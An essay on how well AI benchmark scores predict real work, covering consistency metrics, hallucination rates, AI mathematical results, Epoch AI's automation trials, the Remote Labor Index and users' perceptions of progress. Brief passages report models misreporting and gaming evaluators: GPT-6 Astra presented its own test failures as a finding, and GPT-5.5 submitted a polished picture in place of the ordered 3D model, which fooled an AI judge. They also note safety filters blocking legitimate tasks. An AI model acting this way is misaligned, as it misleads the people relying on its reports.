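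A valid test can measure a real ability, but people can still exaggerate what a high score shows. GPQA Diamond is a set of very difficult science questions that Artificial Analysis dropped in September 2026 because the best models had saturated it. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, is "pretty sure" that models with high scores on it can also answer similar questions. But people described the benchmark as "PhD-level science" and wrongly inferred that a model could do a scientist's job, which also involves choosing questions and running experiments.

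### One right answer and consistently right answers

A benchmark can count a task as solved if the model succeeds on its only try, on at least one of several tries, or on every try. The same model can score very differently under these rules. The table shows the scores if each try succeeds or fails independently of the others.

| Success on one try | At least one success in 4 tries | Success on all 4 tries | Success on 100 steps in a row |
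|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 6% | almost 0% |
| 90% | 99.99% | 66% | 0.003% |
| 97% | over 99.99% | 89% | 5% |
| 99% | over 99.99% | 96% | 37% |
| 99.9% | over 99.99% | 99.6% | 90% |

A company that reports the second column shows what its model can do at its best. The last two columns are closer to the experience of someone who has to rely on the model.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested this difference in *Humanity's First Exam*, which Google published in November 2026. Its 544 questions are easy for people. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a photograph have no steam rising from them, and another the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four, each with an original and three variations that change such things as the wording, objects or layout.

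The five best of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and close variants, their average fell to 86%. GPT-6.2 Astra did best at 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. All five succeeded at least once on every family, so they could solve these problems but did not always do so. The gap between solving a family once and solving it consistently was much larger among weaker models. The least consistent of the 12 models that Kelly and colleagues feature managed only 18.6%, although it could solve nearly every family at least once. People who use a cheaper model may therefore see far more careless mistakes than they would expect from its best results.

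A score based on one try per question does not show how consistent a model is. If a model always fails the same 3% of questions and always gets the others right, it scores 97% whether it has to be right once or on all four of four tries. If it has a 3% chance of failing each question on each try, it still scores 97% on one try, but only 89% when all four must be right. The first model would be easier to work with, since its users could learn which questions to avoid.

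The exam does not show how often models fail on easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 had answered it wrongly at least once in four tries. They also preferred questions on which a failure would look absurd. The exam therefore leaves out the easy questions that all five models got right every time, which are presumably the majority. Most people can answer the exam's questions, but a tired person might not get every variation right on every try.

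Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with images than with text. This makes sense if a model has misread the picture, because further reasoning would start from the same mistake. Someone who only types questions would see fewer of these errors than someone who asks about photographs, charts or screens.

Benchmark scores may also understate improvement, because small gains in accuracy compound over many steps. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to a benchmark score, which is indistinguishable from chance on a saturated benchmark. But it raises the chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake from 37% to 90%, so a model that looks no better on short questions may be much better on long jobs.

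### Guessing when the answer is unknown

Many tests give no points for either a wrong answer or a blank one, so guessing can only raise a model's score. In actual use, a model that gives a confident wrong answer can harm a user far more than one that admits it doesn't know.

Artificial Analysis measures guessing with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions on a broad range of topics. The firm takes the questions that a model did not answer correctly and calculates how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. It calls the result the hallucination rate. In November 2026, the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. In the firm's late October tests, it was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, but 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, both at high effort.

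A model with a high rate can still know a lot. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest share of correct answers on the same test, behind Claude Fable 5.2. A hypothetical model that knows the answers to 60 out of 100 questions and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest gives about 24 wrong answers, so about 29% of its answers are false. A second model that knows only 50 answers but guesses wrongly on 4% of the rest gives 2 wrong answers, or about 4% of its total. A ranking by correct answers puts the first model ahead, but many people would rather use the second to look up facts.

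These rates cover only the questions that GPT-6.2 Astra failed to answer correctly, and Artificial Analysis removes questions from the test once they become too easy. The rates therefore don't mean that the model gets most factual questions wrong. But rates for models released within weeks of each other differ almost fifteenfold, so a rise in general capability doesn't imply that a model has become better at admitting ignorance. The Intelligence Index gives correct answers on this test twice as much weight as avoiding false ones (10% against 5%), and a user with different priorities might rank the models differently.

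### Problems that nobody had solved

Memorization cannot explain success on a problem that has no known answer. In July 2025, several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) noted that these puzzles had known answers, so solving them did not imply that models could do mathematical research. Models began doing such research in 2026.

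In May 2026, OpenAI published a model's counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, which had been open since 1946 and concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A week later, human researchers adapted the proof's main technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. The model's proof therefore contained an idea that specialists had not used before and could apply to other problems.

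On 6 October, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of them and solved special cases of another 27%. For 42% of the problems, the release included a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. One result concerned the Riemann hypothesis, which states that certain zeros of a function related to the prime numbers all lie on a single line. The model proved that none of these zeros lies in a substantial part of the region where mathematicians had been unable to rule them out. Tim Santens, quoted in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), had considered such a result "complete science fiction". On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the full hypothesis with the company's internal models.

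*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) gives the broadest count, ranking open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. People and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months to early December 2026, more than in all of 1992 to 2025, when the most in any one year was four. Mentions are an imperfect measure of importance, but the ranking does not depend on which problems AI companies choose to publicize.

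In the same count, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share, 21%, in the October release. These figures are relevant to the suspicion that AI merely searches quickly for counterexamples, which may take more computing than insight.

A model might appear to solve an open mathematical problem when it has found a forgotten solution in its training data. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician, keeps a list of problems posed by Paul Erdős, and 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025. Some had been solved years earlier, as Quanta Magazine (2026) reports. But it is hardly plausible that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis had gone unnoticed, or that forgotten papers explain hundreds of results across most areas of mathematics.

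Models do draw on what they have read. Roman Sauer, a mathematician, recognized a favourite technique of his in the solutions to two of the October problems, which he said "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions deeply creative. Epoch AI had written in August that, as far as it could tell from mathematicians' descriptions, AI's insights were all of a kind people regularly have. Neither observation supports the charge of memorization. Mathematicians also make discoveries by applying known methods in unexpected places, and contaminated benchmarks don't test whether a model can do this on an unsolved problem.

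The results are much weaker evidence of dependability. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, and it got results on around 9% of them. That is a major success in mathematics, because a checked proof remains valid however many attempts failed, and the October results took an average of only about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing each. But an assistant that handled 9% of a company's invoices correctly would be useless. Three of OpenAI's proofs were also withdrawn within days, and 14 needed repairs. Such errors matter more in an office where nobody checks the work than in mathematics, where experts and computers look for them.

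The results also do not show that models have improved equally at work without a definite right answer, so they do not refute Newport's argument that the gains have been narrow. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, knew of no direct practical implications of the October results, but in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) he expected some to follow once people understood the new ideas.

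Undiscovered software flaws, like unsolved mathematics problems, have no published answers. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) finds that reports of flaws rose in 2026. AI was credited with most of the increase in cURL and OpenSSL, two widely used internet programs, but only a small share of it in Firefox and Microsoft products. The acceleration was generally weaker for more serious flaws, and databases of flaws that attackers have exploited grew much more slowly than databases of known flaws.

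## How AI does on real jobs without help

A benchmark question normally includes everything needed to answer it, and the answer is right or wrong. Paid work is seldom like that. For example, someone writing an article about a survey must find out what the readers already know, decide which results matter, check the figures, draw the graphs and follow the house style. The request leaves most of this out because colleagues take it for granted. Nobody can list in advance everything a good article would contain, and the job ends only when an editor agrees to publish it.

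The need for someone else's approval is enough to lower AI's success rate substantially. METR studied AI-written code changes that had passed a standard automatic test, and found that the maintainers of the software projects, who decide what goes into the code, would have rejected about half of them. An automatic test checks whether a program works correctly in particular cases, but maintainers have to work with the code afterwards, so they may also reject a change that is hard to read or ignores the project's conventions. At that rate, an agent that passes the test on 60% of problems does work that maintainers would accept on about 30%.

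### Epoch AI's attempts to automate its own work

In February 2026 Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, tried to hand over three of his tasks to AI agents. He chose tasks he expected to be difficult, spent 30 to 60 minutes on each attempt, and counted a result as a success only if he would use it. All three attempts failed, as he explains in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026).

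One task was to rebuild the website for an economic model with more than 40 adjustable parameters. Claude Code soon produced a working site, but many of its predictions were far from the original's and some features were missing. Ho also asked Claude Opus 4.5 for an article about how well people had forecast AI progress. The first draft had no graphs and left out some survey questions. After two rounds of feedback totaling about forty comments, the article still had so many small errors that Ho would rather have rewritten it from scratch.

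The remaining task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch AI's website and to Substack, a newsletter platform. This takes Ho about two hours and is mostly drudgery. Claude's browser extension struggled even to copy and paste the text. OpenAI's browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas, got the main text onto Substack but made up the footnotes.

Ho also forecast when AI would succeed:

| Task | Chance of success by the end of 2026 | Date by which success is about as likely as not |
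|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the website | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write the article, with two rounds of comments | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Publish the article | 10% | Mid-2028 |

Ho finds writing such an article much easier than building the website, yet he expected AI to take longer to learn it.

Epoch AI turned this experiment into a regular test, the Epoch Automation Reports, and published the first results in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each of six models got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would get. Each model had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

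Epoch AI listed the requirements it would expect an employee's work to meet and scored each model by the share it met. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely leave the task to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, at 65%.

Epoch AI would have rejected every one of these results, or sent it back for revision, if an employee had submitted it, so the 65% figure doesn't mean that AI did 65% of the work. The requirements that the models met may also have been the easier ones. For example, models could suggest promising directions for research, but they had trouble turning them into useful experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to write, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as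 a major finding about what the models could do, which would have misled anyone who trusted the report.

In graphic design, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style to follow, but it crammed so much into one graph that readers would have had trouble finding the point. A human designer made a simple chart from the same request. In general, the leading models did best at coding and data analysis, where the goal was clear, and worse at tasks that required judgement. Open-weight models struggled even with the clearly defined tasks.

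Epoch AI had also planned to include a basic chart-making task. It dropped the task because Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing tasks that AI has mastered makes sense if the aim is to find what AI still can't do, but it also keeps the average score down. If Epoch AI keeps doing this, the average could stay near 65% for years while AI takes over one task after another.

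A second round in November tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. Hong reports that none of them met Epoch AI's standard for employees, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on the institute's capabilities index. Fable 5.2 fell short even though it scored 8 points higher on that index than Fable 5.1, a gain that usually takes about seven months. Eleven tasks from one research institute are a small sample, and other employers may be less demanding.

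### Freelance projects and comparisons with professionals

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on a much wider range of work. The non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the projects came from 358 freelancers and took a median of 11.5 hours. An AI agent receives the client's instructions and files and has to deliver everything the client ordered. Human evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

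When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%, or 6 projects out of 240. Claude Opus 4.6 later reached 4.17%. In results published by July 2026, GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. An earlier figure for Fable 5, 16.1%, covered only 218 projects because American export controls had interrupted the tests. Even if Fable 5 had failed the other 22, its rate would have been 14.6%, still well above the other models' rates.

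Some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% came from a better harness. The three newest models worked on a full computer desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and had up to 24 hours for each project. A second agent acted as a demanding client and sent work back until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The budget was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the others, because Fable 5 costs more to run. But Fable 5 did almost twice as well as Opus 4.8, which had much the same harness.

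The quality of failed work also improved, which the automation rate does not measure. One client had ordered a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier AI models, but its prongs were crude up close, and the Center for AI Safety did not consider it professional work. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was a crude, untextured shape.

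An evaluator has to open the 3D file to notice such a trick, which is one reason the index still depends on people. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on earlier models. When it graded newer models, it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%. For Opus 4.8, it accepted 18.8% and the humans 8.33%. It still ranked the models nearly correctly. If other AI judges have the same weakness, tests that rely on them will exaggerate recent progress, because new models' mistakes are harder to see.

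The models did far better on GDPval, another test of professional work. OpenAI had experts compare AI's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. The test has 1,320 tasks from many occupations, and a task takes an expert seven hours on average. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5.2 had matched the professionals by February 2026, and Ho thought Claude Opus 4.6 was probably better still. Yet GPT-5.2 had an automation rate of only 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index.

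This difference probably comes from the kind of work rather than the length of the projects, since models succeed on the index's long projects at least as often as on its short ones. Many of the freelance projects require an agent to operate design or video software by looking at the screen, which models do badly. Ho's explanation is that a benchmark like GDPval has to consist of clean, self-contained tasks so that researchers can test new models quickly and often. Parity is also a lower standard than it seems. A model that beats the professional half the time and does unusable work the other half reaches parity in a blind comparison, but few employers would leave it unsupervised.

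The choice of occupations also affects the result. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, criticizes GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy, because it expects the best models to have most of their effect in a few fields. Its own test, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 areas, including chip design, law, finance and biology. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 12% when the test came out on 1 November 2026. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 19.3% and Fable 5.2 reached 16.4% before the end of the month.

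These percentages are low partly because the firm designed the test to leave room for improvement and gives no credit in law and finance for work that is only partly right. Safety filters also stopped some models from attempting tasks in biology and computer security. Users who need help with those tasks still don't get it, but the scores then reflect a company's policy as well as its model's ability.

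The best AI agents can get through most simulated workdays, but most agents usually fail. ORGWorld, a benchmark reported in December 2026, puts an agent into a simulated company for a nine-hour workday, with a 29-document handbook, 15 simulated colleagues and new tasks that may arrive at any time. The agent passes only if it completes all of its duties and breaks no rules. Fable 5.2 passed 69.6% of 56 such days and Gemini 4 Carbon passed 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models passed fewer than 20%, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). Software checks the results, so every duty must have a definite test of completion. Fable 5.2 did much better here than at Epoch AI, which suggests that it has more trouble with judgement and taste than with interruptions and long lists of rules.

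### Why steady gains can bring no visible benefit

Hong and colleagues say their results may explain why AI has affected the economy less than its scores would suggest. Output that meets 65% of the requirements may be useful, but someone still has to find and correct every mistake. That work helps explain why gains below a capability threshold bring users so little. As models improve, they will meet every requirement on more tasks, and people will then hand those tasks over.

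Suppose that a report takes four hours to write by hand. Checking an AI draft takes one hour, and correcting each mistake takes half an hour. Nobody has to use the draft, so the time saved is never less than zero:

| Mistakes in the AI draft | Time to check and correct it | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7 hours | None |
| 6 | 4 hours | None |
| 3 | 2.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 0 | 1 hour | 3 hours |
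| 0, and the user can safely skip the check | None | 4 hours |

Neither a model that makes 12 mistakes nor one that makes 6 saves the user any time, but getting rid of the last 6 mistakes saves three hours. The last of those hours comes from skipping the check, which is safe only if the model is right practically every time. Ho's article was in the upper part of this table. Forty comments had improved it, but starting again was still quicker.

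Because tasks have different thresholds, the effect on a whole occupation is likely to be more gradual than the effect on any one task. The automation rate on the Remote Labor Index is in effect the share of projects on which AI has reached the standard. A client with one of the projects that Fable 5 completed would have seen AI go from useless to sufficient in under a year, while other clients would have seen better work that still fell short.

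Jobs have a threshold of their own, because most consist of many tasks. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, explains this with a simplified version of a model by the economist B. Jones in Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*. If a share ρ of the work still needs a person, and AI does the rest λ times as fast, total productivity rises by this factor:

1 / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/λ)

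If a worker must still do a share ρ of a job, AI can multiply their output by at most 1/ρ, even if it does the rest instantly. Automating the first half of a job at most doubles output. Going from 80% to 90% automated also doubles the limit, from five times to ten, although it automates only another tenth of the original work. Most of the possible gain therefore depends on automating the last tasks, which may be ones that no computer benchmark covers. Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, but he points out in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that this leaves out most actual jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

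Supporters of any model that fails to be useful could excuse it by saying that it is just short of a threshold. To test the threshold idea, researchers need partial scores as well as pass-or-fail results. If the idea is right, partial scores should rise on tasks that AI still fails, and the tasks with the highest partial scores should usually be the next ones that AI passes. Epoch AI's rubric makes this test possible, but two rounds a month apart are not enough. So far, the chart-making task is the only one that Epoch AI has dropped for this reason.

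### Whether messy conditions only delay progress

The threshold explanation promises sudden benefits only if AI keeps improving at real work, and it might be improving there more slowly than on benchmarks. Barak thinks it probably isn't. He accepts that models do worse when instructions are vague, background is missing and success is hard to measure, and calls this loss a "messiness tax". He suggests that the tax may be a fixed multiplier on the length of the tasks that a model can handle:

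time horizon in real work = c × time horizon on benchmarks, where c is less than 1

If c is 1/8, a model that can do 16-hour tasks on a benchmark can do 2-hour tasks in an office. Both figures double together, so real work stays three doublings behind (8 = 2 × 2 × 2). With a doubling every six months, as Barak assumes for simplicity, users would get the same progress as the benchmarks show, but a year and a half later.

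Some results fit this idea. Demanding greater reliability also lowers performance but seems to leave its growth rate much the same. Barak notes that GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% reliability and only 26 minutes at 80%, but that METR found a similar doubling time for both. METR also measured horizons for operating a computer by sight, which is closer to the messy conditions Barak has in mind. These horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than the main ones, but according to Epoch AI they grew at about the same rate, roughly two doublings a year. At that pace, the gap is a delay of about 2.7 to 3.3 years.

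Later evidence also shows rapid progress in using a computer by sight. Epoch AI tests models on the strategy game Slay the Spire, which they play by clicking on the screen and which requires a long series of decisions. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months, the leading models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty. The models also did reasonably well at a sequel released in 2026, so their success did not come only from having read about the original. But most office work lacks the fixed rules and clear wins and losses of a game.

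METR's study of maintainers gives a rough estimate of the tax. If people accept only half of the work that passes an automatic test, a model has to pass 80% of the time for 40% of its work to be accepted. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% time horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes and a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours. If the same discount applied to METR's time-horizon tasks, people would accept its work on 70-minute tasks only 40% of the time, while the tests pass its work on 12-hour tasks 50% of the time. Halving the success rate can therefore shorten the tasks a model can do at a given success rate by more than a factor of ten. This would fit Barak's suggestion if maintainers kept rejecting about half of the work that passes the tests as models improved. If they came to reject a smaller share, real performance would be catching up with the tests.

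The Remote Labor Index is harder to reconcile with a single multiplier. A time horizon makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI, and the Center for AI Safety found no such pattern in the freelance projects. Models finish some digital art and programming in minutes that would take a person hours, but they cannot transcribe music or test a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly. There is therefore no single task length to multiply by c, and any tax on this work must differ greatly between kinds of project.

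Ho suggests that the rate of growth may also differ between kinds of work. AI companies have more to gain from improving their models at programming than at writing. The United States has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with a median salary of $133,000, compared with around 350,000 writing jobs at roughly $70,000. Writing is also harder to train, because companies can't easily measure whether one article is better than another. These pressures would slow progress in some kinds of work year after year, whereas Barak's multiplier would only delay it. This is why Ho expected AI to build his website a year or more before it could write his article.

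Barak treats the matter as open. His main evidence that the gains extend outside the lab is the rapid rise in people's use of AI, which also depends on price and publicity. The rise in the best automation rate from 2.5% to 15.8% in under eight months is more direct evidence that AI is quickly getting better at messy work. But the harness and the budget changed along with the models, so the rise can't show whether AI is improving as fast at this work as it is on benchmarks. There is also no comparable figure for GPT-4 or the first ChatGPT, so nobody knows how fast AI was improving at such projects before 2025.

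## Whether users can judge progress from their own experience

Researchers choose the tasks in benchmarks and trial projects, but people who use models every day judge them on tasks of their own. Many of these users conclude that little has changed. Their argument runs as follows:

1. If language models had improved greatly, people who use them every day would notice.
2. Many of those people notice little improvement.
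3. So language models have not improved greatly.

Many people say they notice little change, though others, such as the programmers Fowler and Willison, report a dramatic one. The argument therefore depends mainly on whether a large improvement would be obvious to someone doing ordinary work.

### A security company's experience

Dean Valentine made the best case for the users' side in a spring 2025 post titled "Recent AI model progress feels mostly like bullshit". He and three friends had started ZeroPath, a company that uses language models to search software for security flaws. Romero (2025), in *Even Optimists Say Recent AI Progress Feels Mostly Like Bullshit*, thought people should take the post seriously because Valentine, as the founder of an AI start-up, was hardly a sceptic.

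Valentine also had better evidence than most users. ZeroPath had a private benchmark, and its developers were looking for real flaws in customers' code. In its first three months, the company switched from GPT-4o to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made fewer basic mistakes, described flaws better, and soon scored close to the maximum on the private benchmark. After that, ZeroPath tried almost every major release. An updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which users nicknamed 3.6, brought a minor gain, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet brought an even smaller one. OpenAI's reasoning models brought none. ZeroPath's product did keep improving, but Valentine credited ordinary engineering. Most of the other AI start-up founders he talked to, who worked in different industries, had also seen good benchmark scores followed by mediocre results.

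Over the same period, by contrast, Epoch AI's index shows a gain of almost 12 points from the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about as large as the gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. But Valentine's complaint covers only the months after August 2024. The switch to Claude 3.5 Sonnet had impressed him, so his experience doesn't support the broader claim that models have hardly improved since 2022.

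He considered security work a good test of general ability because he knew of almost no public benchmarks for it. A model has to navigate more code than it can read at once, work out what the program is supposed to protect, and understand the code well enough to find where that protection fails.

Valentine offered three explanations for the gap between the scores and his results. One was that AI companies were training their models on the test answers, which he guessed was partly true. Another was that benchmarks, like school exams, consist of short, self-contained puzzles, while a job may depend on remembering something learned half an hour earlier. The third was that developers had trained models to sound smart in conversation. When ZeroPath told a model to report only flaws that an attacker could exploit in a live product, the model often listed "potential" problems anyway. That might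 be a small nuisance in a chat, but the engineers who use ZeroPath's product already have more alerts than they can handle.

### Other explanations for ZeroPath's results

Many readers who replied to Valentine accepted his observations but explained them differently. A Google DeepMind employee wrote that the company had several safeguards to keep test answers out of its training data, but conceded that it tuned its models towards well-known benchmarks and that most benchmarks no longer predicted usefulness well. Another reader pointed out that Kagi, a small search company, had tested models on unpublished questions and ranked them in much the same order as public benchmarks did, which memorized answers could not easily explain.

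Someone who ran evaluations at OpenAI thought Valentine should have called the progress narrow rather than bullshit, because the gains in mathematics and well-defined programming were overwhelming but the public evidence for improvement on vaguer tasks was weaker. Newport took a similar position a few months later.

Other readers asked whether ZeroPath would have noticed if a model had improved. Its private benchmark was nearly saturated, so scores had little room to rise. That can't be the whole explanation, because the developers also found few additional flaws in real code. ZeroPath may also have missed improvements because it had built its harness around older models. Reasoning models needed a different harness to work well as agents. A second security tester, who had seen the same pattern, admitted that their team had not yet seriously adapted its instructions to these models.

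The work may also have been too hard for any model of the time. One reader estimated that finding important flaws in unfamiliar code takes an expert at least a few days. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour on METR's tasks. The horizon could have tripled from 20 minutes to reach that level, and the model still couldn't have done a job that takes days.

A market research consultant reported the opposite. Over about six months, AI tools had gone from being worth an hour of staff training to being able to automate about half of the firm's work, mostly by making people faster. Valentine and the consultant were judging models from roughly the same months, and both may have been right about their own work.

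### What happened to AI security work within a year

A reader later asked Valentine whether his experience had changed since the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Someone, apparently Valentine himself, replied that it was "completely different" and that the flaws ZeroPath was finding using OpenAI's newest Codex models were "crazy".

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, described a similar change on the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever, saying that models had gone from finding very little to finding real bugs that people care about. *AI and software security the slop becomes signal* (2026) reports that the volunteers behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, used to receive many worthless AI-written bug reports, but by May 2026 were getting more reports than ever, and better ones. The developers of Firefox and the Linux kernel had noticed the same change.

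Claude Mythos Preview found 271 vulnerabilities that were fixed in Firefox 150, according to LWN's *Firefox*. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, wrote that computers had been "completely incapable" of such work a few months earlier. It also wrote that it had not found any kind of flaw that humans could detect and the model could not. Mozilla was comparing the model with expert researchers who reason through source code, the work Valentine had wanted models to do.

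Valentine was probably right about the models he tested, but his results were a poor guide to what models could do a year later. They also can't show when the improvement happened. Models may have improved steadily at security work while his results were flat, without becoming good enough to find more flaws, or the decisive improvement may have come only afterwards. Partial scores on the flaws the models missed would have helped distinguish these possibilities.

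### How a large improvement can look small

An invented example shows how someone could use a much better model every day and hardly notice. Suppose that a person makes 100 requests a week, of which 90 are easy, 8 are of middling difficulty and 2 are hard:

| Kind of request | Number per week | Old model's success rate | New model's success rate | Old model's successes | New model's successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
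| Easy | 90 | 98% | 99% | 88.2 | 89.1 |
| Middling | 8 | 50% | 90% | 4.0 | 7.2 |
| Hard | 2 | 0% | 50% | 0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 100 | | | 92.2 | 97.3 |

The number of successes rises from about 92 to about 97 a week, which may feel like a small gain. Failures fall by about two thirds, from 7.8 to 2.7 a week, and the new model completes half of the hard tasks, up from none. On the easy requests, which take up most of the week, the improvement prevents less than one failure.

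A person who kept a tally would very probably see the difference after a week with each model. However, few people keep one, and improvements usually arrive in smaller steps. If the same gain came in seven equal releases, each would add about 0.7 successes a week, which is less than the weekly total would vary by chance. A user keeping a tally would need roughly 40 weeks on each model to be reasonably sure that one release was better than the last, assuming that requests succeed or fail independently. But a new model has typically taken the lead on Epoch AI's index about every seven weeks.

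Someone with harder work would notice a much larger difference between the same two models. A researcher with 20 easy requests, 40 middling ones and 40 hard ones would see successes rise from about 40 to about 76, while someone with 100 easy requests would see them rise from 98 to 99. In a 2025 online discussion, one heavy user gave a similar explanation for the disagreement about progress. The user said that models were already good enough for many tasks, so further improvement there didn't stand out, but that the user's own work was close to the limit of what models could do and seemed to be getting easier very quickly.

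Counting successes also treats every request as equally important, so a weekly tally would give help with a diagnosis the same weight as help with a recipe. One freelancer told the AI interviewer for Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* that Claude had helped to reach a correct diagnosis after more than nine years of misdiagnosis.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, found a similar split between ordinary and hard tasks when Claude Fable 5.2 came out in November 2026. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) judged the model not appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but recommended it for difficult, complex or long tasks. Mowshowitz kept Opus 5.5 as the default and considered it better for editing. Benchmark gains over Opus 5.5 were also minimal on some tests and large on others. Mowshowitz gave most weight to a large gain on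 the Remote Labor Index because it meant Fable 5.2 could do work that had previously been impossible. This is one person's judgement, but it shows that a user can see little difference in daily use and still consider a new model a major advance.

### Habits and expectations

People learn what a model can't do and stop asking for it. If the user in the example has stopped making the two hard requests, successes rise from about 92 to about 96 out of 98, and the user never discovers that half of the hard requests would now succeed. ZeroPath may have had a similar problem if its harness suited older models best.

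Practice can also make progress look larger than it is. As people learn to write clearer requests and choose suitable tasks, they get better results even from an unchanged model. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that individual employees produced more as they adopted new AI tools. The tools may account for most of that increase, but practice could have contributed too.

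A user's expectations may rise as fast as the models improve. Suppose a user always gives a model the hardest tasks it has an even chance of completing. According to METR, those would have been software tasks of about three and a half minutes for GPT-4 and about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. Both models would have failed half the time, so a user who looked only at the failure rate would have seen no progress. Mowshowitz complains in *AI 155 welcome to recursive self improvement* that people call an achievement a huge deal or impossible, then shrug when it happens and choose a new one.

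First impressions of a new model can also mislead. In *AI #133*, written soon after the launch of GPT-5, Mowshowitz argued that the botched release of a very good model had given many people the wrong idea about the pace of progress. Some users, for example, judged GPT-5 through a faulty router that did not always give them the model behind the high scores.

Some people have never tried the best models. In May 2026, ChatGPT's free users had a model that scored far below the full GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's index, so they could not have noticed the latest improvements. Those scores are evidence that access matters, but the effects of habits and rising expectations on people's judgement are more speculative.

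### Pleasant writing mistaken for intelligence

Users can also see progress where there is little. In March 2025 Thane Ruthenis, a sceptic of the current approach to AI, argued in *A Bear Case* that developers can make a model seem smarter by giving it a better personality. Ruthenis guessed that this was the main reason people loved the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An update to GPT-4o also seemed to change little except the model's personality, yet people said it felt much smarter.

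Valentine's results give some support to the guess about Claude, because the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Ruthenis had in mind brought ZeroPath only a minor gain. But a model could improve at many things without getting much better at finding security flaws, so the comparison can't show how much of Claude's popularity came from its personality.

Ruthenis had also been misled at first by reports from Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and summarizes what it finds. The reports seemed intelligent and dense with information, but on closer inspection most of the text was what Ruthenis called slop, and the impression of intelligence disappeared. Ruthenis also suspected that when an answer is vague, as it often is in philosophy or brainstorming, readers may pick the most sensible interpretation and then credit the model with the idea.

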